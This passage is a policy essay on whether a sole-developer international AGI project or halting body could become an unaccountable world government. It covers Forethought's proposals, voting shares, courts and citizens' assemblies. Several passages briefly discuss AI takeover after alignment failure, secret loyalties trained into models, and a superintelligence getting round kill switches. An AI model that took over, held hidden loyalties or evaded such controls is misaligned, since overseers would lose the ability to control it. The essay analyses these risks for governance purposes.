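The argument assumes that developers can align AI, that is, make it reliably pursue chosen goals. Someone then has to choose those goals. Developers already write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that set out how an AI should behave. Forethought thinks the most obvious arrangement is for the governing board to have the final say over the project's document, including when its guidance is unclear or somebody wants to change it. The board would then control the project's AGI and the later systems the project built.

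A large enough intelligence explosion would soon lead from AGI to superintelligence. The project might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought, following Bostrom, defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. It might automate over 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Forethought admits that this is speculative.

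At that point the project would decide what happened to everyone else. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

Barnett and Hanson did not explain why power over AI would spread to other matters, but this argument provides a reason. Control over data centres may be little use for running schools or collecting taxes, but a superintelligence could help with both.

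It would also remove an obstacle to coups. Hadshar points out that anyone who wants to launch a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. According to a summary of her interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she expects AI to let a very small group carry out huge projects without anyone else's consent. A project whose soldiers were machines would not need the loyal national armies that Wendt's world state depends on.

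### Whether the board would control its AI

If alignment failed, the board would not rule anyone. An AI with goals nobody chose might take over, which could produce a singleton in Bostrom's sense but hardly a government. Forethought lists this as a separate possibility, which is reasonable in an argument about who would hold power if the technical work succeeded. But the possibility matters just as much to a government deciding whether to found a sole-developer body, because the body might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

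The AI might also obey someone other than the board. Hadshar worries that the head of an AI company could train secret loyalties into its models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes contracting out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The people training the AI would then work for a contractor, and the board would need its own experts to look for secret loyalties. Researchers do not yet know how to find these reliably.

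Founders could try to restrict the board by restricting the AI. Forethought's draft treaty suggests rules to stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. This would help, but such a rule would only partly bind a board that could amend it, and a board that decided what the rule meant in a crisis would be close to Schmitt's idea of a sovereign. If nobody could amend the rule, the AI would have to enforce it against the board. One reader of Forethought's note objected that an AI which rejects anything that would overthrow human rule has itself taken over. "Taken over" is a stretch, since people might still make nearly all the decisions, but the reader is right that voters wouldn't gain the final authority the board had lost.

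### Speed, duration and concentration

Forethought thinks the project's power would depend on how fast AI progress became, how long the rapid progress lasted, and how much of it the project could achieve without relying on outsiders.

An example shows why the first two matter. Suppose the closest rival is seven months behind when the leading project hands its research over to AI, and this makes the leader's progress ten times as fast. Over the next seven months, the leader makes progress that would have taken 70 months at the old pace, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader began. The lead has grown from seven months to nearly six years. If AI only doubled the leader's speed, the lead would grow to 14 months.

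Suppose the tenfold pace lasts only three months, after which the leader hits some limit and returns to its old speed. Its lead grows to 34 months' worth of progress. But once the rival automates its own research and also speeds up for three months, the lead shrinks back to seven months. The leader would have only a few months to use its advantage.

Concentration matters because a project that needs other people's chips or factories has to keep those people cooperative. Rivals could also steal the model, which might erase the project's whole lead at once. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that building superintelligence first would not by itself give the United States supremacy over China, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. If Chinese AI always remained nearly as good, China would probably not be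 disempowered.

Nobody knows how large a gap would be decisive. The example above measures progress in AI, and a project would have to turn that progress into weapons, wealth or influence before it could dominate a country with nuclear submarines. It might do this quickly, perhaps through cyberattacks or persuasion. If it needed new factories and a large army of robots, other countries would have more time to notice and respond.

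### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI already helps to build AI, but it is hard to say how much it speeds up the work. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, reported in February 2026, programmers from the first experiment took about 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took about 4 per cent less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI.

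People inside AI companies report bigger gains. In the same month, Anthropic published a survey of 16 employees who had used its latest model. Their guesses of how much it had raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. None thought the model could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. The sample was small, and the employees were judging their own employer's product. Developers have released better models since both studies, so the effect has probably grown.

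AI can make programmers much faster without speeding up AI progress by as much. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)). Researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI is accelerating its own development, but it is far from enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

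Bottlenecks of this kind may not hold progress back for long. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably bring roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once it can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even if developers stop adding compute, improve their methods more slowly, and get no help from AI in designing better AI.

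If they are right, progress could be very fast without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. But this supports only part of Forethought's argument. If many laboratories and countries all had AI systems that were good at AI research, they could share in the rapid progress, and then no project would gain a decisive lead.

### How far rivals lag behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. Epoch compared models using an index that combines many tests of ability, but a model can do well on such tests without being equally useful in practice. It also compared only models that developers had made available. The important lead would be between the systems they use internally, and a company that kept its best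 model secret could be further ahead than the index implied.

A gap of this size would not be decisive at the usual pace of progress. If it became decisive in the example above, that was only because the leader sped up so much before its rival did.

However, today's competition is a poor guide to how far ahead a sole-developer body would be, because members would stop their own companies from competing with it. Forethought also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is decisively ahead and can slow down at dangerous moments. That lead would make the project safer, but it could also let the project dominate everyone else. A body founded to end the race would therefore create the large lead that is one of the conditions for Forethought's argument, and that competition between companies tends to prevent.

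Such a body might not succeed. Forethought lists bureaucracy as a drawback of an international project because it could make the project fall behind its competitors. It would also be harder to keep the models secret with more countries involved.

### What other governments could do

Forethought thinks a private company is the kind of developer least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more physical power, can watch what the company does, and can take control once it sees how powerful the company is becoming. But the government has to notice in time. Hadshar expects outsiders to know little by default about what AI companies can do, and a very fast intelligence explosion might leave officials only weeks to find out. If the government did step in, as Forethought expects, the danger would then come from the government. Forethought fears that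 the resulting national project would be hasty.

No higher authority can control a national project in the same way, but other countries could still demand access to the model by threatening war or refusing to supply parts of the chip-making process. A coalition would be harder to constrain from outside because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it could include every country that makes essential chip-making equipment. If the Netherlands were a member, for instance, outside countries could not threaten to withhold ASML's machines.

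The ranking seems right about outside pressure. But Forethought's own proposal leaves a gap in the supply chain. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet the proposal does not make Taiwan a founding member, in the hope that this will encourage China to join. Taiwan depends heavily on American protection and might not dare to use its control of chip production against the project, but China might try to seize that control.

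Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition because it thinks several governments would be less likely than one to turn the project into an autocracy, though it says this is only one consideration. A coalition might therefore reduce the risk of a world dictatorship while making a world government more likely, so people who fear both have to decide which worries them more.

Countries left out of the project might also act against it before it gained its advantage. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. Forethought warns that the prospect of a world government could provoke countries into stealing the model, taking shortcuts on safety or bombing data centres. It recommends that the project offer them a share of the profits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

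The profits could help, but a decisive strategic advantage would let the project break its promises without consequences. A government convinced by Forethought's argument would know this, and would have the most reason to attack while an attack could still succeed. To reassure that government, the project would have to give it some lasting physical means of stopping the AI, but Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

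### The six tests before and after the decisive lead

Forethought's design for an international project, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit could buy access to some models and trade in AI products. Those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

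The table compares the design with the halting body that Scher and colleagues propose. Its last column applies if the project has gained a decisive strategic advantage and its board controls the AI.

| Test | Halting body | Intelsat for AGI at first | Intelsat for AGI with a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | One subject, with wide edges | One subject | Any |
| 2. Control over its own powers | Yes, if the United States and China agree | Yes, if a large enough majority agrees | Yes |
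| 3. Force | Borrows it; states can refuse | None; relies on trade penalties | Its own, if it wants |
| 4. Reach to individuals | Mostly through national laws | Mostly through members and contractors | Direct where it chooses |
| 5. Universality | Nearly complete in practice | Members, with pressure on outsiders | As far as it chooses |
| 6. Freedom to withdraw | Mainly on paper | Members that leave lose chips and votes | Only if the project allows it |

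At first, Intelsat for AGI looks less like a world government than the halting body does. It has no inspectors in countries that refuse to join, and its treaty does not call for military strikes by members. After it gains a decisive lead, it resembles the dominant state in the earlier comparison, and this requires no change to the treaty.

A narrow charter therefore protects people less from this body than from a halting body. If the officials of a halting body tried to take over the world's tax policy, they would need governments to enforce their orders, and governments that thought the officials had exceeded their mandate could refuse. The directors of a sole-developer body could use their own AI to help them break its charter, and they would need less outside help as the AI improved. The American plan of 1946 would have given an international authority the world's dangerous atomic plants,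 but the authority could not have used those plants to work out how to escape its charter.

Physical safeguards would constrain the project more than its charter could. Forethought proposes dividing the data centres among the founding members, letting all their leaders use kill switches, and encrypting the model so that each founder holds only part of it. These measures are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. They would not protect outsiders from a plan that the founders supported, and a superintelligence might find a way round them.

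The project would be a de facto world government if it used its advantage to rule. Arguably it would be one even if it chose not to, because everyone else would be free only as long as it allowed them to be, like the subjects of a kind emperor. Forethought would make the founding arrangement explicitly temporary, which gives members a chance to replace it, but only if the project is willing to be replaced.

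### A monopoly over fewer kinds of AI

The project might not need a monopoly over all frontier AI. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests limiting the monopoly to training that both exceeds a compute threshold and aims at particularly dangerous abilities. Forethought worries most about the ability to automate AI research or chip design, because that could cause an intelligence explosion. The monopoly would also cover AI for producing other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered viruses.

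Governments could implement this by requiring companies to get permission for every large training run. They would give permission to trusted companies that accepted oversight and agreed not to make their models much better at automating AI research. Alternatively, governments could require no permission and only ban training large models that are much better at automating AI research. Forethought considers this second option less restrictive but riskier.

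Either way, companies could still develop advanced AI for medicine, education or forecasting. Governments might encourage the most useful kinds with grants, prizes or promises to buy them. Forethought particularly wants AI that helps people negotiate agreements and understand policy choices, so that they can keep up with rapid change.

Large training runs are so expensive that officials would have to watch only a handful of companies. They could test models repeatedly during training or place supervisors inside the companies. Forethought accepts that the law might not be able to define the forbidden abilities exactly, but notes that laws against financial fraud work even though they cannot specify every form of fraud.

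The compute threshold in Forethought's draft treaty is a thousand times the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, so many fewer developers would need permission. The project could lower its threshold as training became cheaper, but it would then have to supervise more people.

The distinction between permitted and forbidden AI may be harder to maintain than Forethought hopes. AI research consists largely of writing and testing software, and helping people write software is one of the most profitable uses of AI. A company would struggle to sell an excellent programming assistant that didn't also help AI researchers. Forethought recognises that someone might also train a permitted model further until it had a forbidden ability, and it isn't sure that separating permitted from forbidden AI is technically feasible.

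If the distinction held, a narrower monopoly would make the project much less like a world government in its early years. The project would control fewer people, and other countries would have good AI of their own. Those countries would also have less reason to join a race or to fear being cut off, so the project could not blackmail them as easily.

But the project would keep its exclusive right to automate AI research, which Forethought thinks could produce a decisive strategic advantage. It could still leave everyone else behind, perhaps more surely than if it had also banned cancer-screening AI. Restricting the monopoly reduces the project's everyday power without removing the main reason to fear it. That reason would go away only if the project itself also refrained from automating AI research, which would make it close to a halting body that also builds useful AI.

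Forethought also hopes to spread power among the project's developers. Hadshar generally worries about international bodies that put all AI development into one institution, and prefers a body that contracts with several competing developers. Competition would give the board more than one source of advice and make it harder for a single company to capture the project, but it would not weaken the board's control over what the companies built.

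### Shares in a company instead of an intergovernmental monopoly

In 2025, Bostrom proposed an alternative called open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The companies would have stricter internal rules than most large firms. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate them for safety but promise not to nationalise them. The companies might also put data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. Foreign rivals could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

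Bostrom thinks investors would have a personal interest in defending the companies' property rights, and that these rights may be more reliable than a new institution created for the purpose. The AI industry already partly resembles his model, so governments could move towards it without first negotiating a large treaty.

Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than an American government project. If Americans, who are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, ownership would score about 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimates that global share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. The difference is small, and share ownership is an imperfect measure of control, since a poor farmer in Malawi would have no more say over a company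 in California than over the American government. But governments and charities could buy shares for poor people, and taxes on the profits would spread some of the benefits.

A company of this kind would fail nearly all the tests for a world state. It could not give orders to any government, it would have no troops, and its shareholders could sell their shares. The host government would still have authority over it, which is why Forethought ranks companies as the developers least likely to take over.

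That is also the model's main weakness. A government that believed a company was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would have an overwhelming reason to seize the company, even if it had promised investors not to. Bostrom expects legal obstacles and the interests of powerful shareholders to make this difficult, but Forethought expects governments to intervene anyway. Property rights have survived many crises in the United States, but none in which the property might let its owner rule the world. Forethought's expectation therefore seems more plausible if progress is very fast. Bostrom's safeguards would have a better chance of working if progress were slower.

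The number of companies also matters a lot. In one version of the model, governments help a single company get far ahead, for example by restricting its competitors' access to chips. This would replace an intergovernmental monopoly with a private one, and Forethought's argument would also apply to that company if its government failed to control it. In the version with several companies, none could easily dominate the rest, but each would still face pressure to release its systems before they were safe.

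Open global investment would not end the acute risk period by itself, because owning shares in a careful company does not stop a careless one. Bostrom suggests investment might make rivals such as China less eager to race, though he doesn't expect them to abandon their own projects under present conditions. He also allows for international agreements, including arms control. If those agreements had to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, enforcing them would require something much like a halting body.

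## Whether such a body could be held to account

Bostrom's investor-owned AI company would at least answer to the government of the country where it was based. A body founded by many governments, with power over all of them, would have no government above it. An institution is accountable if other people can demand reasons for what it does, judge its conduct and penalise it for misconduct. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) adds that both sides must accept the standards and the judge's right to apply them. A government that bombs a rival's data centre may restrain the rival, but on this definition it does not hold the rival to account.

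Accountability means judging officials after they act, though fear of it may deter them beforehand. Checks and balances require several people to agree before anything happens. The American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. If a halting body carelessly let someone build an AI that killed everybody, nobody would be left to punish its officials, so only checks help against the worst mistakes. Accountability is more useful against lesser abuses, such as harassing researchers or granting licences to friends.

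### Answerable to whom

People who complain that an international organisation answers to nobody often mean that it answers to the wrong people. Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation model, in which officials answer to those who gave them their power, from a participation model, in which they answer to those their decisions affect. The World Bank does well under the delegation model. Rich countries hold most of the votes on its board, and when senior officials such as its former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz seriously antagonised the American government, they had to resign. The Bank does worse under the participation model, because villagers whose valley it helps to flood have no comparable power over it.

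MIRI's draft treaty would create a similar accountability gap. Its inspectors would answer closely to the US and Chinese governments, but a researcher in Seoul whom they barred from training a model could not remove anyone responsible from office.

Grant and Keohane conclude that multilateral organisations are more accountable than most of their critics think, and in many respects more accountable than powerful states. Governments supervise and fund these organisations. Hardly anyone can punish a great power, which mainly risks its reputation and the goodwill of its peers. France, Germany and Russia denied that the American attack on Iraq in 2003 was legitimate, but the United States attacked anyway. A body able to halt frontier AI might therefore be held strictly to account by great powers that hardly anyone abroad could hold to account.

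Their article lists seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003) had listed eight, including elections, which he and Grant left out because no global institution holds them. The last two columns of the table apply the seven mechanisms to bodies that Grant and Keohane did not consider.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | Halting body | Sole developer with a decisive lead |
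|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors, on their staff | Works | Works, but not against the people at the top |
| Supervisory | Member states | Works for members with votes | Works only if the board allows it |
| Fiscal | Those who provide the money | Works | Fails, since the body could earn its own |
| Legal | Courts | Partial, through courts in member states | Fails if nobody can enforce a judgment |
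| Market | Investors and customers | Hardly applies | Fails if there is no other supplier |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Weak | Fails, since it has no equals |
| Reputational | The public | Weakened by secrecy | Weak |

Secrecy would make both bodies harder to hold to account. Grant and Keohane think information is the easiest part of accountability to improve, because so many people can now publish what they know. But inspectors could not publish everything they found in a laboratory without teaching others how to build dangerous AI, so outsiders would often have to trust the body's own explanation for closing a project.

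### No voters, no rivals and no outside court

National governments face voters, foreign governments and judges. A world body would lack voters from the start, and might lack the other two.

Grant and Keohane doubt that global elections are feasible, because there is no global public. No law defines who would belong to it, and few people think of themselves as members. In surveys taken in 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. It is also hard to decide who should have a vote on a given issue. If being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could demand a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. This difficulty is smaller for AI, because the feared catastrophe would kill everyone. It would still be extremely hard to organise an honest election among eight billion people, many of whom have never voted in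 one.

A halting body would weaken but not end the protection that foreign governments give to people fleeing a tyrant, since some 200 governments would remain, most of them with armies. If a sole-developer body gained a decisive lead, no other government could shelter anyone from it.

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states and gives advice to UN bodies, so individuals can't sue the UN there. They usually can't sue it in national courts either, because international organisations have immunity. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of the UN's immunity. The Secretary-General apologised in 2016.

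### Laws that voters can repeal

Many people think that only a legislature they can vote out should make the laws they live under, and Kratsios's speech to the Security Council relied on this idea. John Locke defended a strict version of it in 1690. He argued that the people lend a legislature the power to make laws, so the legislature has no right to pass that power on. By this reasoning, Congress would have no right to let a world council set limits on AI research.

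The worry applies even if world officials are well-meaning and competent. Suppose a council forbids a line of medical research by mistake. Voters in an ordinary democracy could elect a new majority to repeal such a ban. Under the book version of MIRI's treaty, voters who replaced their government would change at most one vote in fifteen. Under the two-member version, a new American president would need China's agreement to lift the limits, or would have to withdraw from the treaty on its harsh terms.

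Defenders of international bodies reply that national democracies also put judges and central bankers outside voters' direct control. Andrew Moravcsik, whom Grant and Keohane quote, thinks critics of the European Union should compare it with real democracies rather than an ideal one. This is a partial answer, because a parliament that dislikes its central bank can change the law, and Britain was able to leave the European Union. To stop AI everywhere, an international body would have to make repeal and withdrawal difficult.

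Parliaments could recover some control by instructing their delegates. In Denmark, ministers must get a mandate from a committee of parliament before they negotiate important European laws. A similar committee could oversee each country's delegate to an AI council, provided its members could see secret evidence. Other countries could still outvote the delegate.

The objection to rule by officials people can't remove also counts against leaving AI to national legislatures. If an American company built AI that killed everyone, Brazilians would die too, though they can't vote out members of Congress. Grant and Keohane point out that elections can make a government serve its own citizens at the expense of foreigners. So people who raise this objection need to explain why they accept foreign legislators exposing them to mortal danger. They could plausibly answer that a small risk is less of an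 imposition than a command, but that answer is much less plausible for a serious chance of extinction.

### Nagel's uncomfortable answer

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought accountable world institutions might come only after unaccountable ones. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argued that full standards of justice apply only where people live under a common sovereign that coerces them and acts in their name. Without a world sovereign, he held, people in different countries owe each other basic decency but not the equal treatment that citizens can demand from their own state.

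Nagel then argued that, for global justice, "the path from anarchy to justice must go through injustice." States rarely began as fair agreements. Somebody first concentrated power, usually by force, and the people subject to it later demanded a say in how it was used. He expected global institutions to develop the same way. Powerful countries would create unjust institutions that suited them, and other people would gradually take these over for better purposes.

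A halting body would begin as an arrangement between two great powers, but if Nagel is right, that is not a decisive objection to it. He was describing a likely path, however, and did not claim that every unjust institution improves. He also admitted that it is often unclear whether, for a given problem, injustice is better than anarchy.

His argument also depends on why rulers made concessions. English kings needed taxes, and Grant and Keohane note that Parliament's control of money was fundamental to its rise in the seventeenth century. Other rulers needed soldiers, or workers who could strike. A halting body would need money, inspectors and armies from its members, who could demand reforms in return. A sole developer whose machines did the work and the fighting would need very little from anyone, so it could remain at Nagel's first stage indefinitely.

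### Vetoes and the cost of each one

The simplest protection against abuse is to require more governments to agree before the body acts, but this also makes it harder to stop a violator.

Suppose ten members vote independently on whether to shut down an AI project. If the shutdown is justified, each member has a 90 per cent chance of supporting it. If it is an abuse, each still has a 50 per cent chance of supporting it, perhaps because of pressure from allies.

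| Votes needed | Chance that a justified shutdown passes | Chance that an abusive shutdown passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 99.8% | 38% |
| 7 of 10 | 99% | 17% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 5% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 1% |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 0.1% |

The figures are invented, but any similar ones would give the same pattern. Giving every member a veto prevents almost all abuse but also blocks most justified shutdowns. Requiring eight votes seems much better, because it prevents most abuse and still allows most justified shutdowns.

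Real governments, however, vote in blocs, which makes both kinds of mistake more likely at many thresholds. The violator may also be a member. If it has a veto, as the great powers do in the Security Council, the body has no chance of shutting down its project, however many other members are alarmed.

Founders can reduce the drawback by setting different thresholds for different decisions. A sole-developer body can require almost all members to agree before it trains or releases a powerful model, because disagreement usually only causes delay. When a body has to stop someone else's dangerous project, delay may be the worst choice. A low threshold for temporary shutdowns and a high one for making them permanent would suit a halting body, although its members could then harass a rival with repeated temporary shutdowns.

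### A coalition of democracies with fixed votes

Founders also have to decide which countries get votes and how many each gets. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies should control the first AGI project if that project might become a world government.

Its first reason is that the United States would probably refuse to join a global democracy because it would lose too much power, and pushing for one might lead it to build AGI alone. The second is that a coalition would gain most of the available moral diversity, meaning the range of values among the people in charge. Going from a dictator to a government that represents 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold.

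Forethought's third and most controversial reason is that including everyone might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey across 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

The survey only weakly supports the design. People who tell an interviewer that they like strong leaders may not want one to rule the world, especially a foreign one. Governments would cast the votes, not randomly chosen citizens. The 31 per cent share is also not negligible, so a coalition of democracies would still need protection against its own authoritarians.

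The argument about moral diversity is better, since a hundred million people probably hold most of the values that eight billion do. But people also want votes to protect their interests. A Nigerian may share an American's values and still want to stop Americans from taking her country's minerals. The nine founding countries in Forethought's design have about 760 million people, or roughly 9 per cent of the world's population, and counting by multiples makes it easy to overlook the 91 per cent who live elsewhere.

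Forethought wants to fix each country's votes in advance because advanced technology might let countries increase their populations very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens. If votes depended on population, the fastest-growing country could take over. It wants to weight the votes because, if every country had one vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought notes that these aims conflict in the long run, because fixed weights will stop matching populations as they change.

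In the proposed project, voting power would depend on shareholding. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Other investors could gradually buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including enforcement and the choice of goals for the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and, according to Forethought's summary of the design, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

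The second condition, the founders' agreement, is important. The United States and the other founders would together have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to outvote everybody else. If shares that nobody had bought yet did not count, the United States alone would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, slightly more than two-thirds. Only the need for the founders' agreement would then restrain it, but the draft treaty text mentions only the two-thirds requirement.

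If the founders' condition applied, the United States would need five of the other eight founders to agree, which would be a real limit on its power. However, it could also block any enforcement against itself, and so could any four founders that wanted to protect an ally. Forethought applies the same rule to releasing a model and to punishing violators, although caution favours a high threshold for release and a lower one for punishment.

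Forethought expects a coalition to resist autocracy partly because the median leader of a group of democracies is less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. This holds if every leader has an equal vote. If one country has 52 per cent of the vote, its leader is the median voter on every ordinary decision, so the other leaders' better intentions would matter only on major decisions.

Forethought concedes that the group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Even if the project offered the people left out a share of the profits and made them promises, they could not hold it to account, because they would have no way to punish it for breaking its word.

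Forethought's defence is that the realistic alternatives are worse. It accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but considers it less feasible and more likely to stall in the Security Council. This argument is reasonable for Americans and their allies, but it is less likely to persuade China, which might prefer a race it could win to a monopoly controlled by the United States. Under the design, China would be invited to join, but only as a buyer of some of the remaining shares.

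### Courts, and the case of Yassin Kadi

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda. All member states had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by passing a regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence. He had no court to appeal to, and any one of the committee's fifteen members could block his removal from the list.

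Kadi sued in the European Union's courts. In 2005 the lower court mostly declined to review the regulation, because that would have meant reviewing the Security Council's decision. The European Court of Justice disagreed in 2008, saying that it could not overturn a UN resolution but could overturn the European regulation that carried it out. The regulation had violated Kadi's right to property and his right to defend himself, so the court annulled it as it applied to him and gave the Union three months to remedy the violations.

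The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The UN committee took him off its list in October 2012, almost eleven years after adding him, and the European Court of Justice upheld his second victory the following July. It found that the Union had produced no evidence for any accusation specific enough to answer.

Cases like this put pressure on the Security Council to change its procedure, and in 2009 it created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. Until 2011, one member of the committee could still keep a person on the list. Since then, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The Council created the power first and added the safeguards later, under pressure from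 people subject to it, which is a small example of what Nagel had in mind.

Kadi could win in court because the Security Council relies on states to enforce its decisions. European officials had frozen his money, and they obey European judges. An international body that relied on national police to stop frontier AI would be open to the same kind of review. But if the body were the sole developer of frontier AI and had its own machines, it would not need anyone whom a judge could command.

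Mistakes in judicial review would also be more dangerous for AI than for bank accounts. If a court wrongly released one man's assets, the UN's sanctions on everyone else would still work, but a single dangerous AI project that one country's courts wrongly allowed to continue could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers might move to wherever judges were most sympathetic. A special court for the whole treaty could prevent this, and it could keep a project closed while it heard the case. But it would need judges who could understand secret technical evidence, and it would have to decide in far less than eleven years, or an innocent company would be bankrupt before it won. Governments would also choose the judges, so the strongest members might try to appoint people who would favour them.

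### A citizens' assembly

Another proposal would have ordinary people do some of the supervising. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, calls for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments. Landemore is a leading advocate of assemblies whose members are chosen by lot, like a jury.

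Landemore and Tang do not think a world power is necessary. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. All of them would rather have the stag, and they leave their posts only if they doubt that the others will stay. Nobody in such a game has to be forced to cooperate, as long as everyone can see that the others are cooperating. Landemore and Tang argue that this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by AI companies and judge by the companies' own standards can't reassure a rival government.

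The comparison fits governments that are thoroughly afraid of superintelligence. A government that thinks it could win the race safely would rather race than cooperate, and no witness will change its mind. The assembly's members would also depend on experts to know what was happening inside a data centre. And it is hard to see how a Chinese member could be independent of her government, which could refuse to let organisers choose her freely or could punish her for what she said.

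Landemore's August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* sets out a more detailed plan. Because a global assembly would take years, she would begin with a consultation through popular chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. Online discussions between people would then correct that draft. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could approve, change or replace the earlier text. Meta held online deliberations with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022, so the second step is at least technically possible.

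Landemore admits that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that the models summarising their views reflect unusual values. AI companies would also run the first stage, even though the process is meant to lead to their supervision. She hopes the UN would convene the last stage.

The resulting text would bind governments only through reputation, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, though she suggests that countries which refused to take part might lose access to shared research or chips. Such an assembly could therefore demand reasons and judge conduct, but it would need governments to impose any penalty. National experience suggests that this dependence matters a great deal. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved this in a 2018 referendum. In France, the president promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals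 unfiltered, but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

Some critics doubt that randomly chosen assemblies are democratic enough. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, accuses her of trying to rescue the democratic idea by taking the democracy out of it. People can't vote such an assembly out, so it does not satisfy those who want to be able to repeal laws at an election. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to short-lived assemblies and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A few hundred people who meet for some weekends would struggle to oversee a permanent agency.

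Citizens' assemblies might do better with narrower tasks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, then review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. This would help with Schmitt's problem of who decides on the exception, because officials could still act quickly but would not be the only judges of how far they could go. Governments would have to agree beforehand to dismiss officials the assembly found at fault, since otherwise the review would carry no penalty.

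### Catholic teaching on a world authority

The Catholic Church has supported a world authority for decades, but insists that such an authority leave most decisions to lower ones. Under the principle of subsidiarity, which Pope Pius XI stated in 1931, a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do for itself.

John XXIII applied this to the whole world in *Pacem in Terris* in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote that some problems had become too large for separate states, and that the moral order itself required a public authority able to deal with them everywhere. Countries would have to consent to it, because an authority imposed by force would serve the strong or at least be suspected of doing so. It should help states do their work, not replace them.

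In *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), Benedict XVI called for "a true world political authority" that would have to be regulated by law, recognised by everyone and able to make all parties comply with its decisions. He also warned that governing globalisation could produce a tyrannical universal power, and he wanted to prevent this by dividing authority among several levels.

The authority that Benedict describes would do well on most of the six tests for a world state. It would bind everyone, have effective power, and have a much wider remit than an AI agency, including disarmament, food, migration and the environment. Catholic teaching therefore gives some support to people who think a world authority need not be a tyranny. But it relies on consent and self-restraint, and the popes did not specify who would remove officials who lacked either.

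For AI, subsidiarity would leave most regulation to national governments. They can test medical software, compensate people who lose their jobs and decide what children may use. A world body would deal only with the few projects that could endanger people everywhere. As dangerous AI became cheaper to build, national police would be better than foreign inspectors at finding small computing clusters. The world body should therefore check that governments were looking for them and take over only if they were not.

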